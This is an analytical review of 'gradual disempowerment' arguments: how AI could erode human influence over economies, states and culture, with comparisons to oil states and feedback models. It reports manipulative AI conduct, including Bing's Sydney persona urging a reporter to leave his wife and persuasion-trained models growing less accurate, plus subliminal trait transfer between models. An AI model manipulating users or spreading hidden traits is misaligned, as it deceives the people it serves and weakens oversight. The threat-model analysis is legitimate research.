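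Job and wage figures could also look healthy until quite late. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks and then collapse before it can do all of them. While people are still needed for part of the work, automating the rest can make that part more valuable. An architect, for example, earns more if AI handles her paperwork and she can design twice as many houses. Once too few tasks remain for everyone who wants work, people compete for those tasks and wages fall.

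If that model is right, wages could rise before disempowerment, so the forecast is hard to test with payroll data. A better test might be to study companies that have already automated most of their work and see whether owners can still change what their companies do. For example, if shareholders vote to close a profitable but harmful division, researchers could check whether it closes.

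## States and cultures that need people less

Kulveit and colleagues extend their argument about dependence from the economy to states and cultures. History offers plenty of evidence about governments that needed their people to different degrees, but much less about cultures, because until recently every idea had a human author and audience.

### States and culture in the 2023 overview

Hendrycks and colleagues describe states as rivals in a military race, as possible tyrannies, and as authorities that could prevent a disaster. Their remedies include regulation and an international project to build advanced AI, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN. These remedies rely on the same governments that race and might oppress people to protect them, which only works if those governments still answer to the public.

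Their chapter on malicious use describes how tyranny could begin with good intentions. To stop terrorists from designing pathogens, a government might watch everybody and let only a trusted minority use powerful AI. That minority could then become very hard to remove. Past dictatorships needed millions of willing officials, but AI could collect information on people and act on it, so an ever smaller group could control the population. Dictatorships are also vulnerable when the dictator dies, but AI could keep one running without interruption.

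Hendrycks and colleagues make a related point about war. Leaders who send soldiers into battle have to face the public when the bodies come home, which they can avoid by sending machines. In both cases a ruler's need for people limits what the ruler can do, and AI removes the limit. Hendrycks and colleagues don't generalize this into an explanation of why governments treat people well. They also use the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning in 1983 to be a false alarm and didn't pass it on, to show the danger of automated retaliation. They don't discuss how an officer's freedom to disobey might protect people from their own government.

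Most of the cultural risks in the overview are also misuse. Someone could use AI to write a different lie for each of a million voters, or spread propaganda through chatbots that people regard as friends. An authoritarian government could release a fact-checking AI that is right about nearly everything except human rights abuses. People who no longer knew whom to trust might retreat into groups that believed only their own sources.

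Some of the harm happens without anyone intending it. Enraging and addictive content on social media, for example, leaves some users with extreme beliefs. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that whole societies have adopted worse values, as Germany did in the 1930s. They suggest AI agents that imitate one another could likewise acquire goals nobody gave them. This is the closest they come to describing a culture among machines, and they call that part of their paper the most speculative.

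### Taxes, soldiers and laws

The 2025 argument about states draws on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly. He argued that rulers who needed money and soldiers had to bargain with the people who could provide them, and that these bargains helped make governments more responsive. Kulveit and colleagues add that even autocrats have had to educate their people so that their countries could compete economically. They give the examples of South Korea and Taiwan, where democracy followed about two generations later.

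Taxes give a government a financial reason to educate people. Suppose a year of schooling costs $10,000 and raises a pupil's later wages by $3,000 a year for 40 years. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government collects an extra $36,000, ignoring interest. If AI reduces the gain in wages to $800 a year, the government collects only $9,600, which is less than the schooling cost. The financial incentive can therefore disappear even while education still raises wages. Ministers rarely make decisions about schools this way, however.

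The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argues that after episodes of mass violence, many states expanded primary education to teach obedience. This still fits the idea that governments invest in people because they depend on them, since rulers with nothing to fear from a population wouldn't need to make it obedient. But it also shows that a state can need things that people wouldn't choose to give.

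Repression is possible but less reliable when a government needs human police and soldiers to carry it out. A government that mistreats its soldiers' families risks a coup, or an army that stands aside while others overthrow it. Individual officers can also refuse orders. In Leipzig in October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, the security forces held back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. That spring, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the leadership removed him and other commanders carried out the order.

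People have always been able to revolt as a last resort, so even unelected rulers have had a reason not to push them too far. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI surveillance and obedient autonomous weapons would remove that reason. AI could, for example, help governments identify the organizers of a protest before anyone reached the street.

Governments have respectable motives for using AI. AI administrators could work around the clock, apply rules consistently and refuse bribes, and a country that rejected them might fall behind its rivals. AI administrators also wouldn't build up their own power or challenge their superiors for reasons of conscience. This appeals both to dictators and to honest governments that want to end corruption, but either would be removing officials who might refuse an order.

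Law could change less visibly, with legislators asking AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Kulveit and colleagues fear that laws could become so complicated that people couldn't follow them without AI, and that an official who reviewed an AI decision would need another AI to explain it. This might change little for most citizens, since few can read a tax code today. A tenant might even understand her rights better with an AI assistant. The danger is greater if no human lawyer understands the law either, because then nobody could tell whether the assistant was right.

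The citizens of such a country could have honest officials, little crime and regular elections, and still be unable to change anything important. Kulveit and colleagues count this as relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if the state starts to treat people as a nuisance or a security risk and takes away their basic freedoms.

### What oil states show

A rentier state gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states to show that governments become more independent of their citizens when they don't need money from them. People who pay no taxes have less reason to get involved in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. If taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages, governments everywhere might behave the same way.

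Oil states differ widely, however, in how they treat their people. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) repeats the analogy and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Oman, where child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per person, it fell only from 263 to 109.

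The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, think rulers share oil money when they fear being overthrown. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion in the province of Dhofar until the mid-1970s. Saudi Arabia also responded to the threat of unrest in 2011, announcing about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and other benefits as protests spread through the Arab world.

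Qatar fits even less well with the idea that states look after the people whose work they need. Its citizens make up little more than a tenth of the population, and foreigners do nearly all the work in private companies. Yet the government gives citizens generous benefits and foreigners few rights. The likely reason is that citizens could threaten the ruling family, while foreign workers have little power even though Qatar needs them as a group, because the government can send home any worker who causes trouble and hire another.

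Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the "resource curse", the tendency of resource-rich countries to have worse governments and poorer people than one would expect. Oil provides about 30 percent of the state's revenue, and the national oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. But Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service long before it found oil. Its government also still taxes wages heavily, so it needs Norwegians to work. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can cope with a huge windfall, but not what would happen if a government needed nothing from its voters.

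Larger comparisons also disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo concluded in 2011, using data going back to 1800, that greater reliance on oil and minerals doesn't make countries more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil started to hinder moves to democracy after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies took much of the profit, but governments later nationalized the industry and received the money themselves. Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, although those that were already fairly democratic did not.

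If Andersen and Ross are right, AI will turn governments into rentiers only if those governments can tax its profits. That may be hard because technology companies can move their profits to countries with low taxes, as Irwin and colleagues point out. An oil company can't move an oil field. A country that imported all its AI could end up with neither wages nor AI profits to tax, and its government would be poor instead of independent. It might then have to please a foreign company or a foreign power, which would do little to help its citizens.

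AI could be worse than oil in other respects, because it doesn't run out and in time might not need operators. Rulers of oil states have a reason to develop other industries and the skills that go with them, because the oil will eventually run out, and they need people to operate the wells in the meantime.

The evidence from oil states supports a narrower claim than the analogy suggests. A government that doesn't need to tax its people may still treat them well if it is democratic or fears them. The security part of the 2025 argument therefore seems more important than the tax part, though every oil state has relied on human soldiers and police.

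### Two other accounts from 2025

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays from April, builds a whole theory on the comparison with oil. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine think powerful organizations invest in people who earn them money or can affect their hold on power, and would have less reason to do so once AI earned the money. A common objection is that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that the problem is funding rather than demand, because nobody would have a financial reason to pay for the schools.

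They also suggest looking at who pays a country's taxes to tell whether this is happening. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country. If a handful of AI companies and their customers came to pay most of a country's taxes, as oil pays for about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's budget, that would suggest the curse was taking hold. The measure is useful because finance ministries already publish the figures, but it can give false alarms. Ireland gets roughly a quarter of its tax revenue from corporation tax, much of it from a few foreign companies, and remains a healthy democracy. A more informative measure would be the share of a government's revenue that would disappear if its citizens stopped working.

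Drago and Laine assume that people will own and control powerful AI systems, at least for a while, so their main fear is that a small group of humans will abandon everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think that even politicians and owners could lose control. They also give culture a full chapter, whereas the incentive in *The Intelligence Curse* comes from money and power. The two accounts also differ about extinction. When a reader on the forum LessWrong remarked that *The Intelligence Curse* seemed to avoid the subject, the reply was that the series was mainly for a different audience and that its case for action works with "merely catastrophic risks".

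Drago and Laine want to break the intelligence curse with strong democratic institutions and an economy that keeps human work at its centre. They don't think people should rely on frightening their rulers into concessions, as the Omanis did. Rulers can withdraw such concessions later, and Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to make revolts hopeless.

Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, reached a similar conclusion in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, published in January, the same month as *Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that the owners of capital have always needed workers, and that governments have needed large populations to be rich and militarily strong. If AI and robots ended these needs, elites would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a basic income. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme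 outcome.

Carvalho adds a reason to doubt that sympathy would protect people who had lost their leverage. He thinks democratic institutions rest partly on empathy and a shared national identity, and that elites who needed nobody might cut their ties with other people and live in isolated "palace households". Someone who never meets a nurse, a driver or a cleaner may find it easier to forget about them, so moral concern might also depend partly on people needing one another.

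### Ideas and their human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues define culture broadly, as beliefs, practices, values, art and media. They draw on Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's theory that ideas and customs compete and spread somewhat as genes do. Some ideas, such as a good recipe or a way of settling disputes, spread because they help people, while others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses. Both kinds used to depend on living people to believe them and pass them on, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

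The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex and marriage, are an example of a belief limiting its own spread without anyone suppressing it. They had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America, but they couldn't replace them by having children, and only a handful remain.

This safeguard protects the people who hold an idea much better than it protects their victims, and an ideology of conquest may greatly benefit its followers. It is also slow, because an idea can do enormous damage before the communities that hold it fail, especially if it attracts new followers faster than it destroys the old ones. Kulveit and colleagues admit that the protection has always been imperfect and claim only that it ruled out the most extreme harm.

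AI could weaken the safeguard by taking over the work of spreading ideas from people. It can write stories, choose which ones people see and retell them in conversation. If AI systems also became a large part of the audience, ideas that are easy for them to process and repeat would have an advantage. Writers already adapt their headlines to recommendation algorithms, and might come to write mainly for the AI systems that summarize their work. An ideology that was disastrous for people could then survive as long as AI systems kept repeating it.

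People would have good reasons to let this happen. Chatbots offer patience and affection that many people can't easily get from other people, and AI makes personalized entertainment cheap. Once friends and colleagues get their news and jokes through AI, someone who refuses to use it misses out. AI could also produce and test new ideas much faster than people can learn to resist the harmful ones, since people took decades to become wary of spam and online radicalization.

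Human culture could lose influence without dying out. Kulveit and colleagues compare its possible future with that of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and a wider reach than ever but little influence over the countries they live in. The comparison fits relative disempowerment, but those cultures lost their influence through conquest and dispossession, which the 2025 argument doesn't require.

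Much of this framework comes from *Machine Culture*, a 2023 article by Levin Brinkmann and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They argue that intelligent machines are changing how culture varies, how it passes from one mind to another, and which parts of it survive. Their examples include recommendation algorithms, chatbots that people learn from, and new strategies in games. Professional Go players, for instance, have improved by learning from moves that AI invented. Since a culture that includes machines can benefit people, the danger must come from losing whatever made it beneficial.

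Even a culture of machines would need chips and electricity, which companies currently pay for because they want human customers. A chatbot that tried to convince its users that humanity should die out would be bad for business, so its developer would retrain it. This dependence on customers gives people some protection even if they are no longer the only hosts of ideas. The cultural argument becomes much stronger if companies stop needing human customers.

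Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that culture is nevertheless the most dangerous place to lose influence, because people may not notice the loss. People know when they lose a job, but if their values shift, they may be content with the result because they judge it by their new values. This argument is plausible but hard to test, because both satisfied and dissatisfied people could count as evidence for it.

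Sahoo proposes measuring human influence directly. His index is a weighted average of the share of popular works that people create, the share of distribution decisions that people make, how much people interact with one another instead of with AI, and how diverse AI-made culture is. With equal weights, the index wouldn't change if the share of works created by people fell from 80 to 40 percent while the diversity of AI-made culture rose from 40 to 80. Sahoo therefore also proposes that regulators step in when any single component drops sharply. The index still couldn't distinguish a healthy human culture from a cruel one, because propaganda by human writers counts as human influence.

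### Sydney

The main example of machine culture in the 2025 paper is Sydney, a personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. It was emotional, defensive about its identity and sometimes hostile. In one conversation, it tried to persuade a *New York Times* reporter to leave his wife. People posted conversations with it online, newspapers wrote about it, and the articles became part of the training data for later models. Other companies' models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

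Hendrycks and colleagues used the same episode in 2023 to show that Microsoft was rushing its products and couldn't control them. Kulveit and colleagues treat it as an early case of a cultural pattern that spreads because machines can easily represent and reproduce it. They say the harm was small, and that companies now usually adjust their models to prevent the Sydney persona from reappearing.

Sydney is a weak example of culture that no longer needs people. Reporters and users chose to publish the conversations because they found them funny or alarming, and users wrote the prompts that brought Sydney back. Language models can imitate Sydney, as they can imitate Hamlet, but that doesn't show that either character has escaped human control. Sahoo goes further than Kulveit and colleagues and claims that the AI training loop, not people, propagated Sydney. He calls this a miniature case of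 memetic capture, which he defines as a change that people can no longer recognize. That definition doesn't fit Sydney, which was front-page news.

A better example appeared in July 2025 in *Subliminal Learning*, by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues. They gave a language model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained another copy of the original model on those lists, it came to prefer owls too, though the lists didn't mention animals. The trait had passed from one AI system to another in a form that no human reader could have noticed. The effect generally disappeared when the two systems started from different models, so the study doesn't show that traits can spread this way through AI systems in general. The transfer also still depended on the researchers, who chose the trait and ran the training.

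### Persuasion and AI-made content

AI has become good at changing people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. Training models to persuade made them as much as 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them as much as 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference, which counts against the 2023 overview's emphasis on personalized disinformation.

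The models also tended to become less accurate as they became more persuasive. This was a side effect of the methods that made them persuasive, and nobody had asked them to mislead people. The finding supports the 2025 argument that AI can pursue a bad incentive more effectively than people do. A company that trained a chatbot to sell subscriptions might get the same result without intending to spread propaganda.

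In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter because participants had to give up money, whereas they can change a survey answer without caring much about it.

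These experiments show that AI can influence people who are paying attention to it, but not who would decide what it argues for. If political parties use persuasive AI, some people gain influence over others, which is closer to the misuse that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The 2025 argument about culture needs evidence that ideas are spreading because they suit AI systems, whether or not anyone wants them to. A study of academic talks on YouTube by Hiromu Yakura, Brinkmann and colleagues comes a little closer to providing it. The study found that speakers in about 280,000 videos used words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", more often after its release. No one planned this, but a change in vocabulary doesn't show a change in values.

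People also find it hard to tell AI-made work from human work. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) asked 1,634 people to distinguish poems by famous poets from ChatGPT's imitations. Participants were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and in a second experiment readers rated the AI poems more highly. Most participants weren't regular readers of poetry, and may have preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand.

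Music shows that AI-made work can be plentiful without having much influence. In November 2025, the streaming service Deezer reported that it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 34 percent of the new music it received. These tracks made up only about 0.5 percent of what its users played.

Deezer also judged that up to 70 percent of the plays of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent, because people used bots to play the tracks and collect royalties. Bots playing AI-generated music resembles the extreme future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but people set up these schemes to make money, and Deezer stopped paying royalties for the fake plays. None of these studies has found the best evidence of a cultural loss of influence, which would be a change in what people hear and believe that neither audiences nor companies had chosen and that neither could easily reverse.

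### How new the two arguments were

The 2023 overview already made part of the argument about states. Hendrycks and colleagues explained how AI could let a dictator rule without millions of officials, and why leaders who don't need human soldiers might start more wars. Their arguments were brief but gave steps and reasons. They didn't mention that governments might neglect people whose taxes they no longer needed, or that law might become incomprehensible.

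Other writers had covered most of what was missing. In *Homo Deus* (2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that modern states and economies valued ordinary people because they needed soldiers and workers, and might stop valuing them once machines could fight and work. This is the central idea of the 2025 argument about states, but Kulveit and colleagues don't cite Harari's bestseller. Ben Garfinkel made a similar argument about democracy in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), suggesting that automation could take away much of ordinary people's leverage over their governments.

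Kulveit and colleagues added detail more than a new idea. They treated tax, security and law separately, so critics can test each argument on its own, and they used rentier states as evidence. The comparison with rentier states may have been new as an argument about AI, although Drago and Laine developed it much further in the same year. It supported the argument about security better than the one about tax.

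The cultural argument was further from anything in the overview. Hendrycks and colleagues had explained how platforms select addictive content, and their speculation about agents that imitate one another points towards machine culture. But they didn't suggest that ideas had been less harmful because they needed human hosts. Brinkmann and colleagues described how machines create, transmit and select culture, but didn't argue that this would lead to humanity losing control.

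The idea of culture without human hosts is older still. In a 2008 talk, the psychologist Susan Blackmore warned of "temes", ideas that machines copy, vary and select. She said that temes still needed people, but that once machines could reproduce on their own, they could carry on even if the planet became uninhabitable for humans. Kulveit and colleagues don't cite her either. They seem to add the claim that culture's dependence on human hosts has been protecting people, and an account of how that protection could weaken gradually, before machines can do without people. The claim seems new so far, and it has much less evidence behind it than the argument about states.

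## Whether economy, state and culture weaken human influence together

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence over the economy, the state or culture to spread from one system to the others, and they devote a chapter to explaining why. They regard checks and balances as the natural objection to their argument, since losing influence over one system would be less serious if people could use the other two to win it back. Workers who lost their wages could vote for a government that taxed AI companies, and citizens whose government ignored them could organize a boycott or change public opinion.

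"Gradual Disempowerment" gives three reasons why human influence over the economy, the state and culture may weaken together. One system can influence another whether or not the result serves human values, so a company can lobby for a harmful law as easily as for a good one. Using one system to correct another shifts the burden onto the first. And companies, governments and audiences all have the same incentives to replace people with AI.

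### Six channels

In an appendix, Kulveit and colleagues list the channels through which the economy, the state and culture influence one another. The table gives invented examples of how people's influence might grow or shrink through each channel.

| Direction | Main channels | A use that protects people | A use that weakens them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy to culture | Advertising, sponsorship, ownership of media | A publisher pays human reporters | A social network promotes its own AI companions |
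| Economy to state | Lobbying, donations, politicians' desire for growth | Unions fund candidates who protect workers | AI companies fund candidates who oppose regulation |
| State to economy | Law, taxes, trade policy, property rights | A tax on AI profits pays for an allowance | A subsidy makes it cheaper to replace workers |
| State to culture | Censorship, school curricula, arts funding | Schools teach pupils to question chatbots | A ministry bans criticism of its AI |
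| Culture to state | Public opinion, protest, leaders' ideologies | Voters insist on human judges | Voters come to trust AI more than elections |
| Culture to economy | Tastes, attitudes to work, stigma | Graduates refuse to work for a harmful company | Customers stop caring whether a person made something |

Changes in the economy, state and culture can reinforce one another. A company that replaces its workers with AI can spend part of the savings lobbying for a law that makes replacing workers easier. If the law passes, the company has even more to spend. It can also spend money persuading the public to support replacing workers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI.

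Their historical example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing both politicians and public attitudes. But politicians and the public eventually turned against it. American states sued the companies, governments taxed cigarettes and restricted advertising, and broadcasters warned people about cancer. These efforts worked, although millions of people died before they did. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42 percent in 1965 to under 12 percent in 2022.

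Influence can therefore spread through these channels in either direction. Losses will reinforce one another only if those who gain from replacing people also use the channels more effectively than those who lose. Kulveit and colleagues think the gainers will have a strong incentive to do so, and that AI might be better than people at spotting opportunities. A few companies with a great deal at stake are also easier to organize than millions of people who each lose a little, though the millions have more votes.

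The shared incentives are a weaker reason to expect losses to spread, because they could harm all three systems without any one affecting the others. But systems that fail together can't compensate for one another. Suppose each system has a 20 percent chance of failing people. If the failures are independent, there is a 0.8 percent chance that all three will fail. If a single cause decides all of them, the chance is 20 percent. Shared incentives could therefore make checks and balances much less reliable even if losses didn't spread.

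### When the state pays its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues use redistribution to explain the shifted burden. Suppose AI has replaced most of a country's workers, and the government taxes AI profits to pay every adult $2,000 a month. People can still afford rent and coffee, so the economy still responds to what they want, but only because of the government's payments. Since the government now gets that money from AI companies, it has less reason to listen to its citizens, as in a rentier state.

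Workers can no longer put pressure on the government by withholding their labour or taxes, and the government has also gained leverage over them because it can cut off their income. Someone who organizes a protest might lose the money she needs for rent.

Redistribution accounts for only part of this. Automation ended people's wages, and the taxes on those wages, before the government paid anyone an allowance. Without the allowance, they would have had no leverage as taxpayers and no income either. The allowance gives the government something to threaten them with, but it also gives them money to spend, save or donate to an opposition party. The example shows that they would be less secure than their bank balances suggest, but it doesn't show that redistribution leaves them worse off than automation without it.

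Alaska has a small version of this arrangement. Since 1982, the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Governor Bill Walker cut the payment roughly in half in 2016 because the state had a large deficit, and Alaska's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. In 2018, voters elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full payment, but the legislature has usually paid less than the original formula would require. Electing a governor who took their side didn't secure Alaskans the money. Most of them also had other income. People who lived on an allowance would have more reason to fight a cut but might have less power to do so.

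The design of the payments could reduce the danger. A government would find it harder to punish one protester if the law required it to pay every adult the same amount. It would have still less control if citizens owned shares in AI companies. People would then depend on courts to enforce the law or protect their shares, but they already depend on courts to protect their homes and savings. Shifting the burden to another system is dangerous mainly when that system is unreliable, or when the extra burden makes it less reliable.

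Kulveit and colleagues also describe remedies that shift the burden between culture and the state. People might ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, which would give it more power over what they read. For example, if the state refused to license chatbots that spread "divisive" views, a later government could decide that its critics were divisive. Giving citizens more power over the state would instead expose it to whatever AI has done to their opinions. Kulveit and colleagues say these remedies can backfire, but not how often they would.

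### The shell game

Jan Kulveit has since described how experts can overlook the problem even when each of them says something reasonable. If the concern is that AI could deprive workers of economic power, they reply that the state will redistribute the profits. If it is that the state might lose interest in its citizens, they reply that democratic institutions and cultural values will prevent that. If it is that culture might drift away from human interests, they suggest there may be an economic or political solution. Kulveit compares this to a shell game, in which a swindler moves a pea between cups, because the hard part of the problem always turns out to be in another system. He has found this particularly common among specialists in one of the systems.

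His observation helps explain why separate studies of wages, government and culture might all be too optimistic. Each could treat the other systems as fixed even though AI is changing all of them. But the observation doesn't show that an expert is wrong to rely on another system. If democratic institutions were robust enough, an economist could safely rely on them to handle redistribution.

People who accept the gradual disempowerment argument can also defend a claim about one system by appealing to another. Asked why the owners of AI companies would lose control, they can reply that the state might stop protecting property. Asked why the state would do that, they can reply that AI companies will have changed people's values. To settle the disagreement, both sides would need to say what would still protect people in one system if the other two were already failing. In the state, that might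 be a constitution that is hard to amend, or soldiers who would refuse to fire on a crowd.

### Connections in the 2023 overview

Hendrycks and colleagues ended their 2023 overview with a short discussion of how risks interact. In one example, competition leads a company to spend less on information security, its AI system leaks, and someone uses it to cause harm. The other example is a feedback loop. Researchers under competitive pressure mistake general progress in AI for progress in safety, development speeds up, competition intensifies, and companies put even less effort into making their systems controllable. They write that sources of risk may "combine, trigger, and reinforce one another".

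These loops connect hazards, such as races, accidents and misuse. Kulveit and colleagues focus more on connections between the systems people would use to deal with hazards. A leaked AI system makes an attack more likely, but voters can still demand better security. If AI companies gain control of the regulators, voters may find it much harder to get anything done about the leak.

The 2023 discussion contains one link of the kind described in 2025. In a single sentence, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI manipulation could undermine democracy and so make permanent totalitarianism more likely. In the terms of the 2025 appendix, this is culture influencing the state, but they don't follow the influence any further. Although they argue that hazards reinforce one another, they only mention that damage could pass between societal systems.

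Their practical conclusion fits both accounts, however. Because the risks are connected, they recommended broad measures as well as narrow ones such as technical research on controlling AI.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulating disruptions

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) came much closer to the claim about societal systems. It first appeared in January 2024, a year before *Gradual Disempowerment*. She revised it in January 2025 and published it in *Philosophical Studies* later that year.

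Kasirzadeh proposes an accumulative hypothesis of existential catastrophe, in which AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's resilience until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor but the total can be disastrous. Many writers assume instead that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing power. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, calls such a catastrophe the decisive moment of human history.

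She explains the process with systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. It begins with a disturbance, such as a fault in an AI model, which spreads to other systems that rely on the model. Errors then compound or feed back to where they started. As these effects accumulate, the whole system may eventually cross a threshold and change abruptly.

Kasirzadeh applies this to economic, political and military subsystems. Some feedback loops operate within a single subsystem, as when governments increase surveillance, citizens resist it, and governments respond with more surveillance. Others connect subsystems, so that economic changes affect politics, and military needs shape AI development.

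Her main illustration is an imagined "perfect storm" in 2040 called MISTER, for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. By then, AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Basic income schemes fall short, partly because companies resist the necessary taxes. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people who have lost trust in the news and in their governments can't cooperate to restore order. AI failures disrupt healthcare and communications, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

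This story already includes some of the channels in the 2025 appendix. Companies use economic power to block a tax, and cultural distrust makes governments less able to act. Kasirzadeh also argues that society becomes less able to correct itself as disruptions accumulate, so each new disruption is more likely to make things worse. The general idea that societal systems reinforce one another therefore wasn't new in 2025.

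But in Kasirzadeh's scenario, the systems break down, which is bad for nearly everyone, including AI companies. In the 2025 scenario, people lose the ability to direct the systems, though these may work better than ever, with rising output and efficient public services. Kasirzadeh's argument doesn't depend on institutions needing people less, and it doesn't include the idea that correcting one system can shift the burden to another. Decades of stable markets and reliable electricity would be evidence against her hypothesis but compatible with gradual disempowerment.

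Kasirzadeh also has to explain why a collapse would be permanent, since humanity survived the collapse of earlier civilizations. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse might reach everyone, but not why the survivors couldn't rebuild. It can also aid recovery, as when scientists around the world shared data on the virus and companies had effective vaccines within a year. Kulveit and colleagues can explain permanence more easily, because in their scenario a powerful state with AI police might remain to stop people from regaining control.

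### How strong the links would have to be

A simple model shows why the strength of the links matters. Suppose AI directly removes a fraction *s* of people's influence in each of the three systems. Suppose also that each unit of influence lost in one system causes a further loss of *c* in each of the others. If *d* is the total loss in each system, then:

d = s + 2cd, so d = s/(1 − 2c)

If *c* is positive, a loss of influence in one system spreads to the others, and if it is negative, people respond to the loss by strengthening their influence in the others, for example when unemployed workers become more active in politics. The figures below are illustrative and assume a direct loss of 10 percent (s = 0.10).

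| Effect of each other system (c) | Total loss in each system (d) |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 1.00 |

When *c* is 0.2, the direct loss of 10 percentage points causes a further loss of 4 points in each system. Those 4 points cause another 1.6, and so on, until the total is about 17. As *c* approaches 0.5, each round of losses is nearly as large as the one before, and the total grows without limit. People would lose all their influence at a *c* of 0.45.

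Mild reinforcement would therefore make disempowerment somewhat worse, while strong reinforcement could turn a small loss into a complete one. Even with a negative *c*, people would still lose 7 percent. If AI directly removed most of their influence in every system, they could end up with very little whether or not the losses spread.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking how changes in one system affect the others, including the role AI plays in lobbying and financial regulation. They don't estimate how strong these effects are, and nobody else seems to have measured them. A realistic model would also need six different values of *c*, one for each channel, and these could change over time. For example, people who lost their jobs might at first demand more from their government, but be afraid to once they lived on its allowance.

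In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) offers a much gloomier model, in which AI systems direct governments' attention to dramatic crises. These emergencies use up the money and expertise needed to prevent slower problems, so governments delegate more decisions to AI and become less able to question it. Meanwhile, the AI keeps pursuing the values people gave it decades earlier, even if people have changed their minds. Sahoo expects similar shortsightedness to spread between the economy, politics and culture.

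In Sahoo's simulation, human institutions lose the capacity to recover within 15 to 20 years. Remedies such as formal ways to contest AI decisions delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it. These figures depend on Sahoo's assumptions, so they aren't evidence that the links are this strong in reality.

Sahoo proposes "firewalls" between the systems, including capital controls, limits on corporate political speech, and cultural institutions protected from economic and political pressure. In the simple model, cutting every link would set *c* to zero. That would reduce the total loss from 17 to 10 percent if losses had been spreading with *c* at 0.2, but increase it from 7 to 10 percent if people had been compensating for their losses with *c* at −0.2. A barrier in one direction may be safer, such as restricting companies' donations to politicians without restricting politicians'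 power to regulate companies.

### Would people fight back?

The most direct criticism of these accounts is *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), by Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences. Jedlička objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only positive feedback, which makes losses worse, and leave out the negative feedback that could slow or stop the process. He thinks they depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

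Jedlička can point to many historical examples of opposition. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed the machines that threatened their livelihoods, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He adds that many of the workers threatened by AI are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. He can imagine politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, and radicals who have lost their jobs or their autonomy.

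Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. People who expect AI to make them powerless may instead act in time to prevent it. He uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that is caused by the expectation of superhuman AI and could happen before such AI exists. The pauses and calls for restraint at AI laboratories in 2026 suggest that expectations can already influence AI development, though so far they have caused no such break.

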